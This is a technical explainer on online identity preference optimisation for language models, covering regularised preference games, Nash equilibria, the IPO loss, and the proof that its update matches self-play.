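# Online identity preference optimization (online IPO) as a route to Nash equilibria

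## Preferences, reference policies and the regularised preference game

Online identity preference optimisation (online IPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of its own responses. At each step the model writes two responses to a prompt, a second model trained on human judgements estimates which of the two people would prefer, and a squared loss (the IPO loss) shifts the first model's probabilities accordingly. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* and proved that this training comes to rest at the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which a player's payoff is, roughly, its chance of winning such a comparison. They called the result surprising because the original IPO did not involve games.

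### Policies and preferences

For each prompt, a language model's policy, π, is a probability distribution over possible responses, and π(y) is the probability of response y. The theory treats each prompt separately, so the notation omits the prompt.

The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. One of the two has to win, so p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, and a response compared with itself scores 1/2. Averaging over responses y' drawn from a policy μ gives the win probability p(y ≻ μ), and also averaging over y drawn from a policy π gives p(π ≻ μ), the rate at which π beats μ.

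People can't compare every possible pair of responses, so in practice a preference model is used to estimate p. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) built theirs from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The prompt contained a text and two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They mapped one of the model's outputs to a number between 0 and 1 and trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons. The trained model agreed with human raters on about 78% of a set of high-confidence test pairs. Any equilibrium then found in training is an equilibrium for this estimate of p, including its errors.

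The other ingredient is the reference policy, π_ref: a fixed copy of the model from before preference training, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Training pays a penalty for moving away from it, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

This is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref would rarely give. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses that resemble its training data, which often came from the reference policy or a similar one. The developers may also already know that the reference policy is safe.

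### One score per response, and where it fails

Most work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a shortcut at this point. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a single score r(y) and the gap between two scores fixes the preference:

p(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

RLHF assumes, as chess ratings do, that each response has a single score and that the difference between two scores determines how likely one response is to be preferred to the other. It fits these scores to human comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise its average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same assumption but doesn't train a separate scoring model.

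Bradley–Terry gives each response a numerical score, so if y₁ usually beats y₂ and y₂ usually beats y₃, then y₁ must usually beat y₃. A population's preferences can violate this even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, another third rank them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the rest y₃, y₁, y₂. Then two thirds prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) showed that, leaving ties aside, some assignment of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle.

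It is harder to say how often this matters. Liu and colleagues also proved that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random, from a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses approaches one exponentially fast in n. But a single cycle among thousands of responses may involve only ones that no decent model would produce, and real annotators do not rank at random. With only three responses, they found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings lead to a cycle. Similarly, Munos and colleagues found that their preference model was only slightly more accurate on the summarisation data than a score-based model of the same size (0.78 against 0.76), so scores can't have missed much in that data. Still, the judge in online IPO is a language model, and language models' preferences can also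 form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that this may happen for Condorcet's reason, with repeated choices by a single model mixing several orderings that are each coherent.

### Three responses in a cycle

A small example illustrates the difference between scores and preferences. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, with p(A ≻ B) = 0.9, p(B ≻ C) = 0.8 and p(C ≻ A) = 0.7. The uniform reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's response beats the column's, and the last column gives each row's average.

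| | A | B | C | against uniform π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.567 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.467 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.467 |

No scores fit this table, because they would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once. More strictly, under Bradley–Terry the odds around any loop must multiply to 1, because the score differences cancel. Here they multiply to 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84.

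The cycle is too strong to arise as Condorcet described, from pooling people who each have a strict ranking. Each person can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so pooling such people gives three probabilities that sum to at most 2. The probabilities in the table sum to 2.4, so it must describe either people who are themselves inconsistent or a preference model whose outputs no population of consistent rankers would generate. The theory of the game applies in both cases, since it requires only that p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) sum to 1.

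We can still fit Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences. Munos and colleagues showed that the fit preserves each response's true win probability against the policy that generated the comparisons. With uniformly sampled pairs, these probabilities are the figures in the last column. The fit gives B and C equal scores and places A higher by log 1.5, about 0.41. It therefore predicts that A beats each of the others 60% of the time, when A actually beats B 90% of the time and C 30% of the time. A policy trained to maximise this score with no penalty would always answer A, and a policy that always answered C would beat it in 70% of comparisons.

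The scores also depend on how the pairs are sampled. Drawing the pairs with probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9 for A, B and C makes all three scores equal, although the preferences have not changed. Munos and colleagues proved that the scores must depend on the sampling in some way whenever Bradley–Terry does not fit the preferences exactly. A preference model takes both responses as input, so it avoids this dependence if it is flexible enough and has unlimited data.

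Bradley–Terry RLHF has problems besides cycles. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that it can fail to favour a response that beats every other one in a majority vote. Munos and colleagues give a case where Bradley–Terry holds exactly, yet maximising the average score and maximising the win rate lead to different policies. Three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must make the first response twice as likely as the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average score, because log 9 is large enough to raise the average above log 2. But always giving the third response beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The results differ because a higher score for one response can raise the average without limit, while its win rate can't exceed 100%. A strong KL penalty can impose something close to this artificial-looking constraint.

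### The regularised preference game

Without scores, training needs another objective. It can aim to beat another policy, but that policy has to be specified, and Munos and colleagues let a second player choose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first posing the problem as a game, and gives "von Neumann winner" as another name for the solution. Munos and colleagues took up the version with a KL penalty, which is the version that matters for online IPO.

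Two players each pick a policy. A player who picks π against an opponent's μ receives

p_τ(π ≻ μ) = p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient τ (written β in some papers) sets how strongly the payoff penalises moving away from the reference policy. In the three-response example, τ is 0.1. Always answering A has a KL divergence of log 3, about 1.10, from the uniform reference, so the penalty is 0.11, equivalent to eleven percentage points of win probability. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff. It doesn't affect which π is best, since the player doesn't control μ, but it makes the two players' payoffs sum to 1.

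A best response to μ is a policy that maximises this payoff while μ stays fixed. With no penalty, always giving the response with the highest p(y ≻ μ) would do. With the penalty, the best policy spreads out until there is nothing to gain by moving probability from one response to another, which happens when p(y ≻ μ) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) takes the same value for every y. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / τ )

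where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to 1. At τ = 0.1, a lead of ten points in win probability multiplies a response's odds, relative to the reference, by e, or about 2.7.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Finding one usually means keeping track of both players. Here both players face the same rules, and Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that this symmetry leaves only one policy to find. If π against μ is an equilibrium, so is μ against π. In a constant-sum game, pairing one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another also gives an equilibrium, so π against π is one too. A policy playing itself earns exactly 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) show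 for regularised games of this kind more generally in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. Needing only one policy also matters in practice for language models, because a second player would mean a second set of billions of parameters, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*.

Write π_τ for the equilibrium policy. It is a best response to itself, so

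π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π_τ) / τ )

Game theorists call a solution of this form a quantal response equilibrium. Because π_τ appears on both sides, the formula defines it only implicitly.

The game has only one equilibrium policy because of the KL term. Suppose π and μ were two different equilibrium policies. No policy has a payoff above 1/2 against an equilibrium policy, and the payoffs of π and μ against each other sum to 1, so each must be exactly 1/2. Since μ also has a payoff of 1/2 against itself, π and μ are both best responses to μ, which contradicts the exponential formula because it allows only one. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness differently. They compare two arbitrary pairs of policies and find that all the win probabilities cancel, leaving −τ times a sum of KL divergences, which is zero only if the pairs coincide.

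Without the penalty, the equilibrium may not be unique. For example, if either response in every comparison is preferred with probability 1/2, every policy is an equilibrium of the unregularised game, but π_ref is the only equilibrium for any positive τ.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

The unregularised equilibrium of the three-response game is easy to find by hand. The policy has to leave all three responses level at 1/2, or an opponent could exploit whichever one did better. A gains 0.4 over even odds when it meets B and loses 0.2 when it meets C, so levelling A requires 0.4 π(B) = 0.2 π(C). The same reasoning for B gives 0.3 π(C) = 0.4 π(A). Together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, this yields

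π(A) = 1/3, π(B) = 2/9, π(C) = 4/9

Each response's share is proportional to the margin of preference between the other two. C gets the largest share because A beats B by the widest margin and C beats A.

Liu and colleagues show that when there are only three responses and they form a cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes all three. A cycle within a larger set need not lead to a mixture. In one of their examples, a fourth response beats the three cycling ones with probabilities of only 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. If there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others.

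The unregularised equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least 50% against any policy, but it may not beat any of them. In the example, it scores exactly 50% against every policy, including the uniform reference. Always answering A beats the reference 56.7% of the time but loses badly to C. Munos and colleagues also value the equilibrium's stability. They describe three types of annotator in nearly equal numbers whose pooled preferences cycle. A slight change in the proportions makes a score-maximising policy jump from one response to another, while the equilibrium probabilities move only slightly.

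With the penalty in place, the guarantee applies to the regularised payoff: p_τ(π_τ ≻ μ) is at least 1/2 for every μ. Moving the KL terms across turns this into a statement about win rates:

p(π_τ ≻ μ) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

Against the reference policy, the last term is zero, so the regularised equilibrium wins at least half the time. Against other opponents, the lower bound on its win rate falls as they move away from π_ref. In the example, no policy has a KL divergence above log 3, so the win rate can't fall below 39%. The actual minimum is much higher: solving the equilibrium condition numerically at τ = 0.1 shows that the most damaging opponent always answers A, and π_τ still wins about 48.7% of the time against it. The inequality gives a weaker guarantee for a full language model. With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to zero when an opponent's KL divergence from the reference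 exceeds that of π_τ by 5.

Both guarantees concern averages over annotators and responses. Horwitz and colleagues object that a response that some people strongly prefer and others strongly dislike can have the same expected win probability as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The payoff does not distinguish between these responses, so neither does any algorithm that finds its equilibrium.

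## What the IPO loss learns from a fixed dataset

In the regularised game, both players can change their policies. The original IPO, now known as offline IPO, solves an easier problem in which the opponent is a fixed policy μ, typically the model that wrote the responses in an existing dataset of comparisons. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to train on such a dataset without Bradley–Terry scores or a separate reward model.

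### Maximising the win rate against a fixed policy

Offline IPO looks for the policy π that maximises

p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As Calandriello and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to a player's payoff in the game when the opponent always plays μ.

The "identity" in IPO refers to one choice of function in a more general objective. Azar and colleagues apply a non-decreasing function Ψ to each preference probability, then maximise the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) minus the same KL penalty. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley–Terry holds, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The choice of Ψ matters most when a preference is nearly certain. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising one from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only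 0.4. Under the identity function, the first increase adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.1.

The best policy is therefore the best response to μ:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / τ ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Azar and colleagues verify this by rewriting the objective in terms of π*. Divided by τ, it becomes

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. This formula is explicit, unlike the equilibrium formula, so anyone who knew p(y ≻ μ) for every response could write down π*.

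### From the objective to a squared loss

In practice nobody knows these win probabilities. One could estimate p(y ≻ μ) and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid the work of both steps and learn directly from labelled pairs.

Write s(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its log-probability. For the best policy, s(y) equals p(y ≻ μ)/τ − log Z. Z is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless, but it cancels when we subtract one response's log-ratio from another's:

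s(y) − s(y') = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) ) / τ

Azar and colleagues turn these equations into a loss by drawing y and y' independently from μ and squaring the difference between the two sides. The loss is zero at π*.

The right-hand side still contains the unknown win probabilities, but a dataset has only a label for each pair, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if the annotator chose y'. Azar and colleagues replace the difference p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) with this label. They prove that when y and y' are drawn independently from μ, the two losses differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimizes both. This holds even though the label's average for any single pair is p(y ≻ y'), which is a different quantity from the difference it replaces.

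Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders. Let g be the gap s(y_w) − s(y_l) between the log-ratios of the winner y_w and the loser y_l. One order has the label 1 and the other has the label 0, and their average is

½ [ (g − 1/τ)² + g² ] = (g − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

E[ ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

Training therefore regresses the gap between winner and loser toward the same target, 1/(2τ), for every pair. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5.

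### Why a constant target recovers graded preferences

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting the same margin for all pairs, however strong or weak the preference. IPO does give every label the same target margin, but it can still reflect the strength of preferences, because annotators disagree more often about close pairs and their conflicting labels pull the learned margin toward zero.

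Suppose many annotators compare y with y'. A share p(y ≻ y') of their labels pull the gap s(y) − s(y') towards 1/(2τ), and the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ). A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, which is

p(y ≻ y') / (2τ) − (1 − p(y ≻ y')) / (2τ) = ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ) / τ

An even split gives a target of zero, and only a unanimous preference gives 1/(2τ). Many datasets have just one label per pair, so the loss has to average across similar prompts and responses. How well this works depends on how the network generalises.

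In the three-response example with τ = 0.1, the averaged targets are 4 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 2 for C over A. No policy can meet all three, since the gaps around a loop must sum to zero and these sum to 9. If all pairs are equally common, minimizing the squared loss subtracts 3 from each target, leaving gaps of 1, 0 and −1. The last gap has the wrong sign, since annotators prefer C to A 70% of the time. Training still raises A's probability above C's because A does so well against B.

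The same fit works for any number of responses. Setting the derivative of the averaged loss with respect to s(y) to zero gives, for every y that μ can produce,

s(y) − E_{y'∼μ}[ s(y') ] = ( p(y ≻ μ) − 1/2 ) / τ

The average on the left is the same for all y, so each response's log-ratio is p(y ≻ μ)/τ plus a constant, as in the formula for π*. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) works through this calculation in matrix form. When all pairs are equally common, the log-ratios give the same ranking as the Borda count from voting theory, which ranks each candidate by its average result against the others. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) identifies the Borda count with the least-squares scores for a complete, equally weighted set of comparisons.

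### What the dataset has to contain

The calculation assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same μ, so that every response faces the same mix of opponents. Hand-picked pairs can break this assumption. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives an example with three responses, where the data contain only two comparisons: y₃ beats y₂, and y₂ beats y₁. IPO fits both exactly, giving each pair a gap of 1/(2τ), so y₃ ends up 1/τ above y₁. Adding the comparison that these two imply, y₃ beats y₁, sets a target of 1/(2τ) for that gap too. The least-squares solution then shrinks it by a third, to 2/(3τ), although the added label contains no new information about the ranking.

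*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a test of IPO on three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. When the data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third responses but only 5 of each other pair, IPO gave the second response, the best one, the lowest probability (0.30). With 10 comparisons of each pair, it gave that response the highest probability (0.37). The imbalance only partly explains the error, because the policy had a single adjustable parameter. By the least-squares calculation above, a policy that could set all three probabilities freely would have given the best response the highest probability even with the unbalanced data.

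Later versions of the loss, by Zhou and colleagues and by Horwitz and colleagues, score each response in a pair against a separately chosen opponent distribution, so the pairs and the opponents can come from different distributions. In the gradient that Horwitz and colleagues derive, the pair distribution affects the path of training but not where it converges.

The other requirement is that μ can produce every response that π_ref can (full support). Azar and colleagues prove that π* is then the only minimum. They write the loss as a quadratic in the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities) and show that it is flat in only one direction. Moving in that direction adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. The proof assumes that the policy can set each logit freely, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a neural network's weights will find the minimum.

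If μ lacks full support, the IPO loss has infinitely many minima. Suppose the example's dataset compares only A and B, each with probability 1/2 under μ. Minimising the loss requires A to be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as B, but places no constraint on C. The objective has a unique optimum, which gives C a probability of about 7.5%, but the loss is just as low if C gets 99%. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a more extreme case, in which π_ref never produces the third response. Some policies that minimise the IPO loss give that response positive probability, so their KL divergence from π_ref is infinite.

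A language model gives every response some probability, so full support holds in principle, but a finite dataset leaves out nearly all responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related criticism, that IPO controls only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can fall while their ratio stays at its target value, and the lost probability can go to responses that no annotator has seen.

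### How the solution depends on μ

With only two responses, μ makes no difference. Suppose μ gives y₁ probability m and y₂ probability 1 − m, and let p be the probability that y₁ beats y₂. The difference between their win probabilities is

[ m/2 + (1 − m)p ] − [ m(1 − p) + (1 − m)/2 ] = p − 1/2

and m has disappeared. Against either opponent, y₁ has the same advantage over y₂. Any μ with full support leads to the same policy, including the policy that IPO is training, so offline and online IPO have the same solution. They can differ only when there are at least three responses.

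Once there is a third response, the difference p(y ≻ z) − p(y' ≻ z) usually depends on the opponent z, and μ determines how much each opponent counts. The difference can depend on z even under Bradley–Terry. Suppose one good response beats another 70% of the time and both beat every bad response 99% of the time. The two good responses have the same win probability against bad responses, but their win probabilities against either good response differ by 0.2. If good responses make up a tenth of μ, the average difference is 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 IPO multiplies the better one's odds over the other by 1.2. If μ contains only good responses, the factor is 7.4. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this effect. They also show that the ranking doesn't depend on μ when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a response's advantage never shrinks as its opponent gets worse. Bradley–Terry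 preferences are always strongly transitive.

When preferences form a cycle, the offline policy can beat μ and still lose to another policy. If μ is uniform in the three-response example, A's win probability against μ is ten points higher than B's or C's, and the offline policy at τ = 0.1 is about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) for A, B and C. This policy optimizes the objective, beating the uniform policy 52.4% of the time with a modest KL penalty, but a policy that always answers C beats it about 55% of the time.

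The table gives the offline solution for several choices of μ, with π_ref uniform and τ = 0.1. The last column gives the single response that beats the trained policy most often, along with its win rate.

| μ (A, B, C) | Offline IPO policy (A, B, C) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | C, 55% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.247, 0.011, 0.742 | B, 62% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.952, 0.043, 0.005 | C, 68% |
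| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.035, 0.860, 0.105 | A, 82% |
| 1/3, 2/9, 4/9 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A, 57% |

When μ concentrates on one response, IPO moves the policy towards whatever beats that response, but the preferences form a cycle, so another response always beats the new one. A good data-generating policy doesn't necessarily produce a good trained policy either. In the bottom row, μ is the equilibrium of the unregularised game, so no response has an advantage against it and IPO returns the reference policy.

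IPO can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ with full support, there are preferences under which one response beats every other by majority but IPO ranks another response above it. In their construction for uniform μ, the first response beats each of the others 58% of the time, while the second beats the third 92% of the time. IPO ranks the second response above the first because its average win probability is 0.611, compared with 0.556 for the first.

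This result shows that such preferences exist, but not how often they arise. In a four-response test by Azar and colleagues, IPO at τ = 0.1 chose the response that beat all the others, even though the other three formed a cycle. Chen and colleagues also show that whenever a majority winner exists, some μ puts it first. Concentrating μ on the winner is enough, since every other response loses to it more than half the time. But anyone collecting a fixed dataset would have to know the winner beforehand to sample this way.

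### Why the log-ratios stay finite

Azar and colleagues designed IPO largely to deal with preferences that are certain or look certain in the data. If y₁ always beats y₂, the Bradley–Terry score difference is infinite, and the policy that maximises the score gives y₂ zero probability for any positive τ. Under IPO, every label gives the same finite target, 1/(2τ). If the gap overshoots it, the squared loss rises again and training pulls the gap back. With two responses and a uniform reference, the solution is

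π(y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp( −1/(2τ) ))

which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. The KL penalty keeps its effect even when the preference is certain.

When only a few annotators compare each pair of responses, they often all agree even if the true preference isn't unanimous. If annotators prefer one response with probability 0.8, three of them will all choose it about half the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the pair is then 5 when it should be 3, and an estimate based on log-odds is infinite when it should be 1.4.

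Azar and colleagues also trained policies on a dataset with one comparison for each pair of three responses, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO ended up always giving a, whatever the value of τ, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. Minimizing the IPO loss on these data gives a, b, and c probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32, and 0.23 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the probability of a rises to about 96%, so avoiding a nearly deterministic policy still depends on choosing τ sensibly.

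When pairs are drawn independently from μ, no two log-ratios can differ by more than 1/τ, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This limit is loose at τ = 0.1, where the odds between two responses can change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The difference can exceed the limit with other datasets. For example, if ten responses form a chain in which annotators compare each one only with the next, and every label agrees with the order, then at the same τ neighbouring log-ratios differ by 5 and those at the two ends differ by 45.

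A finite target also limits how much IPO can correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is a change from the reference policy, so a policy can have zero IPO loss and still rank a pair incorrectly. Suppose π_ref makes the worse response e⁸ times as likely as the better one. Even with unanimous labels and τ = 0.1, a policy that reaches the target still makes the worse response e³ (about 20) times as likely. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so differences this large are easy to find between responses of different lengths.

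## Why sampling from the current policy makes the Nash equilibrium the fixed point

The policy that offline IPO learns depends on the choice of μ. In online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues remove this choice by sampling both responses in every pair from the policy being trained, so μ is always the current π. They leave the rest of the loss unchanged. The regularised Nash equilibrium is then the only fixed point of training.

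### The online loss

Each training step samples two responses, y and y', independently from π, and the preference model estimates p(y ≻ y'). With s(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) for the log-ratio, as before, the loss for the pair is

p(y ≻ y') ( s(y) − s(y') − 1/(2τ) )² + p(y' ≻ y) ( s(y') − s(y) − 1/(2τ) )²

Each squared term is the offline IPO loss for one possible outcome of the comparison, and its weight is the probability of that outcome. Drawing a single winner with these probabilities would give the same loss on average, but with more noise. After the gradient step, the updated policy generates new responses for training.

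The online IPO loss is the average of the pair loss over y and y' drawn from SG[π], where SG stands for stop-gradient. The policy determines both which pairs are sampled and the log-ratios inside the squares, but the stop-gradient means that training differentiates only the log-ratios. Each step treats the two responses as if they came from a fixed dataset, although the next step will sample from a slightly different policy. Ordinary training code does this by default, since sampled responses consist of discrete tokens and automatic differentiation does not pass gradients through the sampling.

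### The fixed point

Suppose training has reached some policy π. Because of the stop-gradient, the gradient of the online loss at π is exactly the gradient of the offline loss with μ = π. If every response has positive probability and the policy can set each logit freely, the offline gradient is zero only at the offline solution. So the online gradient is zero only if π is already the policy that offline IPO would learn from π's own responses:

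s(y) − E_{y'∼π}[ s(y') ] = ( p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ) / τ  for every y

The average on the left doesn't depend on y, so this is the same as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / τ )

This condition means that π is a best response to itself, so π must be the equilibrium policy π_τ (Calandriello et al., Proposition 4.1).

The proposition is useful only if such a policy exists. *RSPO* (2025), which generalises the game to other penalties, uses the minimax theorem to prove that one does. The win rate is linear in each player's policy and the penalty is convex, so the payoff is concave in the player's own policy and convex in the opponent's. A game with this kind of payoff always has an equilibrium.

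For the three-response game with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, solving the equation numerically gives probabilities of about 0.392 for A, 0.225 for B and 0.383 for C. The next table checks this solution. Its last two columns should agree, because with a uniform reference the ratio of two responses' probabilities must equal exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their win probabilities.

| | Probability under π_τ | Win probability against π_τ | Exponential of lead over B, divided by τ | Probability relative to B |
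|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.392 | 51.3% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| **B** | 0.225 | 45.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **C** | 0.383 | 51.1% | 1.70 | 1.70 |

No single response beats this policy more than about 51.3% of the time. Against the policies that offline IPO learned from the five datasets in the previous section, the best single response won between 55% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. None of those datasets came from a policy that offline IPO would return unchanged. Given a large dataset sampled from (0.392, 0.225, 0.383), offline IPO would learn the same policy.

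A still wins slightly more than half the time, but the KL penalty stops the policy from shifting further towards A. Moving a small amount of probability from B to A raises the win probability by about 0.056 per unit moved, and it raises the penalty by τ log 1.74 per unit, which is also about 0.056.

### A stationary point of a moving loss

The equilibrium π_τ is a stationary point of the online IPO objective, which is a more accurate term than Calandriello and colleagues' "minimiser". It minimises the loss only if the data distribution is held fixed at π_τ. In online IPO the data distribution changes with the policy, and if each policy's loss is measured on its own samples, other policies can have a lower loss.

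The difference is visible with A removed from the example, leaving B and C with p(B ≻ C) = 0.8, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1. At the equilibrium, B is e³ times as likely as C, so its probability is about 95%.

| Probability of B | Loss on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 25.0 |
| 78% | 22.9 |
| 95% (equilibrium) | 24.2 |

A pair that contains the same response twice has a loss of 1/(4τ²) = 25 under any policy. Mixed pairs have a lower loss, about 16 at equilibrium, but a policy that answers B 95% of the time produces few of them. Differentiating through the sampling as well would minimise the right-hand column, and training would stop near 78% B, a policy that still produces plenty of mixed pairs but has no game-theoretic meaning.

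So the loss curve is a poor guide to progress. In this case, training moves steadily from 50% towards 95%, while the loss first falls by about 2 and then rises by more than 1. Win rates against other policies, or the size of the gradient, are more informative, though relying on a small gradient also has problems.

### The update is self-play

Proposition 4.1 concerns only the point where training stops. Proposition 4.2 shows that at every earlier step, the online IPO update points, on average, in the same direction as the self-play update, which is a gradient ascent step on a player's payoff against a frozen copy of itself. The proof is short if one starts by expanding the squares.

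Let g = s(y) − s(y') be the gap between the two log-ratios. Since p(y' ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y'), the pair loss is

g² − ( 2p(y ≻ y') − 1 ) g / τ + 1/(4τ²)

Its derivative with respect to g is −(2/τ) f(y, y'), where

f(y, y') = p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ( s(y) − s(y') )

This is how far the preference for y over y' exceeds the gap that the policy has already opened between them. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of g with respect to the model's parameters is ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'). The expected descent direction, the negative of the gradient, is therefore

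(2/τ) E_{y,y'∼π}[ f(y, y') ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y') ) ]

The symmetry of preferences now does its main work. Swapping the two responses turns p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 into its negative, and does the same to the gap, so f(y', y) = −f(y, y'). Both responses come from the same distribution, so swapping their names can't change an average. It follows that

E[ f(y, y') ∇log π(y') ] = −E[ f(y, y') ∇log π(y) ]

and the two halves of the descent direction add up instead of cancelling:

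(4/τ) E_{y,y'∼π}[ f(y, y') ∇log π(y) ]

Only f still depends on y', and averaging it over y' gives

p(y ≻ π) − τ s(y) − 1/2 + τ E_{y'∼π}[ s(y') ]

The last two terms are the same for every y. They multiply the average of ∇log π(y), the score function, and that average is zero when y comes from π:

E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

What remains is

(4/τ) E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − τ s(y) ) ]

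For self-play, take the payoff against a frozen opponent. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and the part that depends on the player's policy is

Σ_y π(y) p(y ≻ SG[π]) − τ Σ_y π(y) s(y)

Differentiating π(y) in both sums gives E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − τ s(y) ) ]. Differentiating s(y) in the second sum adds −τ times the average score function, which is again zero. The expectation above is therefore the full gradient, and it equals the online IPO direction without the factor 4/τ.

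The online IPO and self-play updates point in the same direction, but the online IPO update is 4/τ times as large. Calandriello and colleagues call the two updates identical, though their Proposition 5.1 includes a factor of 2/τ. That is half the correct value because the proof weights each sampled pair by p(y ≻ y') alone and omits the case in which y' wins. The factor doesn't change the fixed point, but under plain gradient descent it makes the step larger as τ gets smaller, so at τ = 0.1 online IPO takes a step 40 times as large as self-play would at the same learning rate. In their code, Calandriello and colleagues use a simplified loss, −g + τg² for a winner and a loser. It equals the IPO loss multiplied by τ, minus a constant, so the factor becomes 4 for every τ.

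The self-play gradient also needs a stop-gradient on the opponent. Any policy's expected payoff against itself is exactly 1/2, so differentiating with respect to both players at once would always give zero. With the opponent held fixed, the gradient gives the direction of a small change that would beat the current policy.

The cancellations depend on sampling the pairs from the current policy π. If the pairs came from another distribution μ, the average of ∇log π(y) would generally not be zero, and the win probabilities would be against μ rather than π. Taking several gradient steps on one batch therefore gives the self-play direction exactly on the first step and approximately after that.

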